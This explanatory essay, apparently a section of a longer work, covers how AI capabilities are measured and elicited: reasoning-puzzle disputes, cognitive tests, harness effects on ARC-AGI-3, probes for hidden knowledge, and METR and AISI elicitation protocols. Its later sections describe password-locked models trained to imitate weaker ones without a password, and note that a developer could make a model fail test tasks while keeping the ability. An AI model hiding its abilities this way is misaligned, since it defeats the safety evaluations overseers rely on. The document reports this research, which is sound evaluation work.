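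Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, on which he listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list would be too long. If each move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed, so failure is certain from about that point. But the limit can't be the direct cause of the failures at eight or ten disks, because ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model writes the moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer.

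A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom. If the boat holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the test included such cases.

Rare errors could also look like a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the number of disks. It will complete a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 88% of the time (0.999¹²⁷), a ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and a twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. Its score would plunge even though it chose each move just as reliably. This can't be the whole explanation either, since it doesn't account for models writing less on harder puzzles.

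Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote one that worked. This avoids a long list of moves but risks a false positive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could reproduce the code from memory without being able to plan the moves.

Later tests supported both sides in part. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. The models still went wrong at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because that many pairs need a boat with at least four seats, and with four seats a simple repeated pattern will get any number of pairs across.

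In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their software asked the model for one move at a time, giving it the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. It repeated each request until one answer was far enough ahead in the votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Because the software handled the planning, record-keeping and checking, the model only had to apply the rule once per request. The result is strong evidence that a long task can succeed despite occasional slips, but it provides no evidence that the model could have worked out the solution itself.

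The Apple experiment did find a weakness in the reasoning models of early 2025, which could not reliably write out hundreds of moves that each depended on the ones before, even in instalments. But the experiment was a poor test of whether they understood the puzzle, because a person who understands it perfectly might also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

### Memory and distraction

Children who fail a reasoning test may have forgotten the premises. This explanation is less likely for a language model, because the whole prompt remains available while it answers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on psychologists' tests of working memory, using thirty versions of each prompt.

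All six models could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. They also scored well above people on tests that mix remembering with another task, such as checking sums while memorising numbers. But they had trouble when they had to reorder the list. When asked to repeat 15 digits backwards, one model never succeeded and the best was right 83% of the time. The models were still ahead of people, who typically manage about five digits backwards, but reversing the list reduced their accuracy far more than lengthening it did.

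The models had no such advantage on the *n*-back test, in which letters appear one by one and the test-taker says whether each matches the one *n* letters earlier. With *n* = 2, they were right 68 to 89% of the time, compared with about 91% for people. Gong and Zhang suggest in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that the cause is self-attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out relevant earlier tokens. The earlier letter is still in the model's input, but the model has to pick it out from similar ones, and the right one changes with each new letter.

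Irrelevant material caused the models more trouble than the amount of material did. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds only to the middle letter of a row, for example answering yes if it is C and no if it is B. In "B B C B B", the outer letters suggest the wrong answer. People get 93 to 96% of such rows right. The models got 40 to 60%, about chance, although Llama-3.1-8B got 94% right when the outer letters agreed with the middle one.

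A chain of thought nearly removed the difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B scored 47% on the misleading rows, and a version trained to reason scored 91%. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised the score from 64% to 98.5%. Missing information or a failure to understand the instruction therefore did not cause the standard models' failures. When reasoning, the models often wrote hundreds of tokens or more to do what a person does in half a second.

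Reasoning helped the models little, if at all, on a longer test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The test-taker sorts cards by number, colour or shape, and must work out which rule applies from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. With the instructions people get, most of the models scored around 31%, close to the score from picking one of the three rules at random. Explaining a good strategy raised the best score to about 50%. The reasoning models did slightly better or no better, and some were still writing when they reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

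So memory load does not limit models the way it limits children. A child who can't remember a premise will do better after practising it, or with a picture to look at. A model already has the equivalent of the picture, but it may need help finding the relevant part and ignoring what is out of date. The models tested were small or medium-sized, several generations behind today's best. The comparison with people is also loose, because people saw each item briefly, while the models could refer back to it.

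### Naming the colour of the ink

The Stroop task creates an even stronger distraction. A person sees colour words printed in a different colour, such as "blue" printed in red, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the ink, much as knowing the marble's real location interferes with a three-year-old's answer about Sally.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) argue in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that transformers have no explicit mechanism for overriding an automatic response. They showed models pictures of word lists and asked them to name the ink colours. According to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*, when the words didn't match their ink colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate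 up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When a list contained both matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped almost to zero. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, people stay at around 95% even in very long tests.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models were nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the words with rows of coloured Xs. The models could therefore see the colours and work through a list, so long lists alone don't explain the collapse. They failed when there was a word to read, and they tended to read it instead of naming its colour. In one trial without instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop task but still got three colours out of ten wrong.

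In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. But when a model wrote a program to analyse the picture, it usually got everything right. Patel told Dolan that this doesn't count, because the test is meant to measure whether the test-taker can suppress the urge to read. A person could pass by blurring their vision, and that would invalidate the result too.

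He is right about what the Stroop task measures. The program replaces the ability being tested, whereas in the letter puzzles it replaced counting, which is arguably a separate skill. But the researchers also draw a conclusion about what transformers can't do, and excluding the program matters more for that conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether a model can be trusted to label the colours in a long list should let it use whatever it would have in practice. Patel says that the team doesn't claim language models cannot do the task, and that more training might let them handle longer lists, though he would consider that a specialised skill and not general control. The experiments can't show whether the cause is the architecture or a lack of practice in naming colours, because the results would look the same either way.

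### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Besides tools, a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that runs the test and controls what the model sees at each step and how much of its earlier work it keeps. In September 2026, differences in the harness changed the score of one of the strongest models available by 37 points.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games. As Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains, the player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

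| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI had noticed the problem with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and compacted long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

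If someone wiped your memory after every move in a new video game, leaving you only the notes you chose to write, you could still do well, but you would have to decide what to write down before knowing what would matter. Most of the 37 points probably come from a task demand of this kind. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter gives the model any information about the games, so the model must still work out the rules. The people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so testing with the adapter matches their conditions more closely.

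That is a reason to take 99.9% as the better estimate of what GPT-6 Astra can do on these games. The 62.7% is still valid, because a customer who connects the model to software that discards its reasoning should expect a score closer to that. OpenAI designed both the model and the software it used to score 99.9%.

Comparisons between models can mislead when the models use different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower score came from the standard harness. The article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the newer model is still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of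 92.

Even the same harness may not be equally fair to every model. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning will lose more than one trained to keep good notes. ARC Prize's standard harness is the best available basis for a ranking because it treats all companies alike, but a gap between two models may partly reflect how well each works without its earlier reasoning. Testing every model with both harnesses would show how much of the gap this explains.

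### How far more thinking helps

Testers can also raise a score by letting a model write more before each answer. Most reasoning models have a setting for this, often called reasoning effort, and a token budget limits the total. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores for the same model at different settings, and notes that the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

A model can be capable of more than the flat part of such a line suggests, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW. Even the maximum reasoning within a move had not made up for what the model lost between moves. With the adapter, going from no reasoning effort to high effort added only 3.2 points because the score was already close to 100%.

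The harness also affects how much a model can do with a given number of tokens. TNW reports that ARC Prize compared 167 cases in which the model solved a game at a given effort setting with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, presumably because the model didn't have to keep rediscovering things. If a tester had set a token limit just large enough for the adapter runs, the model would have run out about halfway through a typical game with the standard harness, and the tester would have recorded failures on games the model could solve.

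## Knowledge that a model holds but does not state

A language model can get a question wrong even when it learned the answer in training and has enough room to work through the question. Researchers look for ability that a model's ordinary answers don't show in three main ways. They ask the same question many times. They train a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). Or they fine-tune the model and test it again.

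| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a positive result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One question, asked many times | Many answers from the unchanged model | The model can produce the right answer, possibly by luck |
| Probe | Activations, with correct labels for some of them | Predictions from the probe, not from the model | The activations contain information about the answer, whether or not the model uses it |
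| Fine-tuning | Extra training examples or rewards | A changed model | The changed model has the ability, and the original probably had it too if the training could not have taught it |

### A thousand answers to one question

A model can answer the same question differently each time. If the right answer has a probability of *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

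If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a particular answer on each try, that answer will almost certainly not appear in a single try, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand. If it never appears in a thousand tries, its probability on each try is very likely below 0.3%, though it may not be zero.

A correct answer among many samples is weaker evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. A model that guessed evenly among ten car makers would name the right one at least once in fifty tries 99.5% of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore chose about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who married a particular person or which company makes a given vehicle. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Taking the most likely token at each step answered 21% of the questions correctly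 on average. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question, at least one was right for 44% of the questions, but only someone who already knew the answer could pick it out. Choosing the most frequent answer raised the score only to 22%.

Repeating a prompt may also miss something that a different prompt would bring out easily. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models and found none in which supernatural help or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When he asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 tries, so their absence from the 300 replies doesn't mean the models couldn't produce them. He labelled all the replies himself, and the study can't show why the models avoided these solutions.

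### Internal and expressed knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. They paired each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and defined knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For external knowledge, which is what the model expresses, the score is either the probability that the model writes the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For internal knowledge, the score comes from a probe of the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score reliably ranks more pairs correctly than every external score does.

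One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
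| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored both right answers above all four wrong ones, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries. The definition of knowledge depends only on the order of the scores, so this counts as perfect knowledge even though the probe gave "Volvo" just an 8% chance of being right.

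The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative lead averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, for example, a 40% lead would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. The probe then ranked this answer above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

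The probe is unlikely to have singled out the added answer because it was the only one the model hadn't written. The probe's training examples of right answers were mostly the model's own first choices, and its examples of wrong answers came from more random sampling. If it had only learned to distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones, it would have ranked the added answer near the bottom.

It is less certain that no prompt could elicit this knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues tried only a few external scores and one wording of each question. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers had a small practical benefit, raising the score from 21% to 24%.

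### Facts that some prompts recover

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for stored knowledge in much stronger models, using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, or can answer a question placed after that passage. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that reverse the fact. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

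GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25 to 33%. The definitions account for some of this gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%.

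Uneven luck of that kind would not explain the other results. The models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to write the answer, but no harder in multiple-choice form. Calderon and Yona (2026) add, in a summary with the same title, that a chain of thought recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but not recalled, and only 5 to 15% of those they had not encoded. If the chain of thought had mainly helped the models infer answers from other facts, it should have helped more with the facts they had not encoded.

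Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may be enough to elicit knowledge that seems visible only in a model's activations. They did not repeat the probe experiment on their own models, so this remains a suggestion, but it is a good reason to try several prompts before calling knowledge hidden.

### A probe against the model's own label

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with direct questions about what a user's request requires. They sorted requests into eight classes by whether each one needs outside information, needs calculation or other processing, and changes something, as a booking does. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The probes predicted the class from a model's activations at the end of the request, before the model wrote anything. For the direct questions, the researchers explained the classes to each model, showed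 it four examples and asked it to label the requests.

| Model | Probe | Model's own label | Probe on misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

The probes had trained on 1,600 labelled requests and the models were shown four, so the gap between the first two columns may overstate how much the models know but do not state. Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, using only the words and no activations from the four models. The best classifier scored 86%, 18 points above Llama's own labels. Most of Llama's 26-point gap could therefore come from training on the labelled requests.

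The misleading requests provide better evidence that the activations contain information beyond the wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look something up, but the answer is in the request. The word-based classifiers got at most 39% of such requests right, compared with around 60% for the probes. The probes' scores also fell by 30 points or more on these requests, so they had relied partly on wording.

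Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose or run tools. They acknowledge that the models might express the same labels with another prompt or more training.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of detecting something the model has already worked out. This is possible because the activations still carry most of the information in the text. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations carry all of it, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

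Their solution was to give the probe a second task that it could learn only by memorising. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, because the researchers had made them up. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

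selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely better at grammar but could memorise nearly all of the random labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

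*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though a more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information the activations contain. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A more powerful probe is better for testing whether the information is present at all. But the words themselves already contain most of the information needed to label a noun, so a simple probe is better for finding out what the model has made easy to read.

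Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that random labels work well as a control for single words, but that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. Other controls include training the same probe on a network with random parameters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, tested its probes only on words they had not been trained on. Gekhman and colleagues likewise kept the facts in their test out of the probe's training, so the probe could not have memorised the answers.

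None of these controls can show that a model uses the information. Belinkov describes how Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a certain property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only for generating hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, a researcher has to change the relevant activations and see whether the model's answers change.

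### Truth or the model's own opinion

A probe can also pick up something that usually accompanies the right answer. When asked whether an answer they gave is correct, models mostly say yes if it is right and no if it is wrong. A probe trained to recognise right answers may therefore detect whether the model would call an answer correct, rather than whether it is correct.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated an answer's correctness from the model's judgement of it by collecting cases where they conflict. For example, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then labels this correct. A probe for truth should rank such an answer below a right answer that the model rejects. Lu fitted probes to mathematics questions and tested them on questions about films, and the reverse, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Even when fitted using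 only the true answers, the probes' rankings tended to match the model's opinion instead of the truth in all eight comparisons.

The conflicts came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only from cases where it was confident in its verdict. The result therefore doesn't show how often a probe would be misled in ordinary use. It also doesn't fully explain why Gekhman's probe ranked answers better than the probability of "True" did, since that probability is itself a measure of the model's opinion. But the activations may contain a clearer version of the opinion than the model's one-word reply.

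Researchers also disagree about whether one probe can recognise truth across subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complex statements and short questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed on tasks very different from those they were trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common probes were unreliable on new material and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. A probe's success on one set of questions should therefore count as evidence only that it works on similar questions.

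### Training a model on its own labels

If fine-tuning on right answers improves a model, the answers may have taught it something new. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by giving the model no right answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself.

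Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a solution, gives it whichever label the model considers more probable in light of the labels so far, and corrects any contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. It keeps the change if this raises the score

*U* = *α* × *P* − *I*

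where *P* is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, *I* is the number of contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. Early on, the search sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set. *P* rewards labels that follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness. Without *I*, the search could succeed by giving everything the same label.

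The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new examples:

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

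The reference labels are the benchmarks' correct answers, except for Alpaca, where they are one person's judgements. Five people who tried the blog task were right only 60% of the time, so the model can't have copied its skill from human labellers.

Before this training, the models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks, even with a carefully designed prompt. Fine-tuning on a model's own labels adds practice with the task but no outside information about which examples are right, so the improvement is strong evidence that the models already had most of what these tasks require.

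One weakness is that the benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen the answers in their original training. Wen and colleagues could not check this for the Llama models. They point out that they also used the method to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, with data that this model could not have seen before. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

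The researchers also designed a task on which the method should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. After the search it still did no better than chance, because it had no information about the preference they had invented. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled pairs could probably have taught it the preference, but that would have added new knowledge rather than revealed knowledge the model already had.

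The failure also shows that a model can score poorly on this method and still have the ability being tested. A model as large as the one used can easily tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but the search missed this ability because nothing in the task connected it with the quality of a poem.

### Recovering an ability that researchers concealed

To find out how much an elicitation method misses, a tester needs a model whose real ability is already known. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to answer normally when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The model's score with the password shows what it can do, and the tester then tries to get the same score without the password.

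Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems with the password and 10% without it. If fine-tuning raises its score without the password to 46%, it has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality solutions often recovered the whole ability. Training on one skill could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. A few examples of one skill are unlikely to teach another, so improvement on an untrained skill is better evidence of recovery than improvement on the trained one. When the researchers had no good solutions to train on and could only score the model's attempts, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This still often worked, but less reliably.

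Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they trained some that were harder to unlock because their activations were disrupted when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the harder-to-unlock models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and found that combining methods can also help.

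These experiments test elicitation methods most directly, because the tester knows the right result in advance. But the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves by briefly training the models. A model that has never learned to connect a rare fact with a reversed question may need a different kind of help. A method that recovers 90% of a locked ability therefore might not recover 90% of an ability that a model fails to use for other reasons.

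### New reasoning or more frequent success?

Much of AI models' progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether this training gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compared trained models with their base models by sampling repeated attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

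An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Chance of solving problem A in one try | Chance of solving problem B in one try | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make one of a model's rare successes common while causing the model to lose another. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time mostly increased how often a model reached solutions that its base model could already reach, but that training on worked solutions from a stronger model could add new ones. Wen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that base models already have strong abilities.

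*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a base model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Every answer in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the answer to 63% of the problems given a thousand tries at each. When the study counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. Luck can't fully explain Yue's result, because base models also caught up on programming problems, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Yue's team had also read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them.

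Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found that it solved some problems that its base model failed however many times they sampled it. The model improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. So Yue's finding probably holds for short training on familiar kinds of problem, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

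No finite number of samples can settle the rest of the dispute, because a base model that fails a problem a thousand times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of solving it. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so someone who counts any chance above zero as ability can say that training only made success more frequent. By that standard, a model can also prove any theorem whose proof it might produce by chance. It is more useful to set the number of attempts in advance and check the reasoning as well as the answer.

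### Choosing when to answer

A model might also know something about itself, such as which questions it is likely to get wrong. Asking it is a poor way to find out, because models can state much more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Psychologists who study animals can't ask, so they let the animal choose whether to take a test. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them either take a memory test for a good reward or skip it for a smaller, certain one. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on trials where they had no choice, which suggests they could tell whether they remembered.

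Christopher Ackerman adapted this idea in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). In one game, the model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it has already seen. If both would get 60% of the questions right and the model passes questions on at random, the team scores 60%. If the model can identify the 40% it would get wrong and passes on only those, the teammate gets 60% of them right and the team scores 84%. The score depends only on the model's choices, so sounding modest doesn't raise it.

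In another game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to predict what it would have answered and choose something else. Ackerman found increasingly strong signs of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, but they were imprecise and depended on the context.

Success in the first game may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. A model could pass on questions that look hard for anyone, such as ones about obscure people, without any sense of what it knows. To measure how useful such clues are, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. The two kinds of probe did about equally well, because the models succeeded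 or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A model may therefore have some information about its own memory that an outsider lacks, but much less than its success at predicting its mistakes suggests. Ackerman's game could also test for this by comparing a model's choices with those a second model makes on its behalf, on questions where only one of them knows the answer.

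## How developers and institutes search for a model's upper limit

A tester could try every method described so far on one model and still not know whether another prompt, tool or round of training would raise its score. How much this matters depends on what the score is for. People who publish benchmark results mostly want to compare models, so they usually report one run of each model with standard settings. A government assessing whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks has to consider what the model could do for someone who works to get better results from it.

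In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some improvement. First, someone who steals a model, or downloads one its developer has released, can fine-tune it. Second, the users of a popular model will try far more prompts and tools than any evaluator could. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping the ability behind them. Evaluators make this harder when they try to raise the model's score.

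Different errors matter for the two purposes. If a benchmark underrates every model by about the same amount, the ranking is still right, but giving one model extra help would spoil it. In a test for dangerous abilities, an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while an overestimate can lead to unnecessary delay and expense. In a protocol that accompanies the guidelines, METR (2024) suggests setting the danger threshold cautiously low. A developer whose model crossed it would usually pause and run better tests before paying for precautions against a risk that might not exist.

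The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators always to mark different models' answers in the same way. But to find out what each model is capable of, they may need to use different prompts and settings for each.

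### Keeping the final test separate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a checklist for elicitation in July 2025 and summarises it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The international guide refers evaluators to this protocol, whose main steps are close to METR's.

Evaluators first divide the test questions. The international guide suggests setting aside two to five questions for informal exploration, then using 70 to 80% of the questions to improve prompts and settings and 20 to 30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since someone with thousands of questions doesn't need to tune on most of them.

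An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with any of the prompts. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 63% on average, by luck. It would average 50% on new questions, so an evaluator who reported the 63% would be overrating the model.

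METR wants the model to have at least a chain of thought, a command line and some way of managing long tasks, as well as basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. AISI also suggests generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. If the model or its software has several versions, METR tells evaluators to use whichever does best.

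More elaborate software doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two programming tools, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, with METR's default software. Neither tool did better than the default with the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results like these so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

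### Deciding which failures to repair

After each round, the evaluators read the failed runs to find out what went wrong. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

| METR's term | Example | What to do if it happens in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses for ethical reasons, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and continue or rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
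| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it during development and accept any failures that remain |

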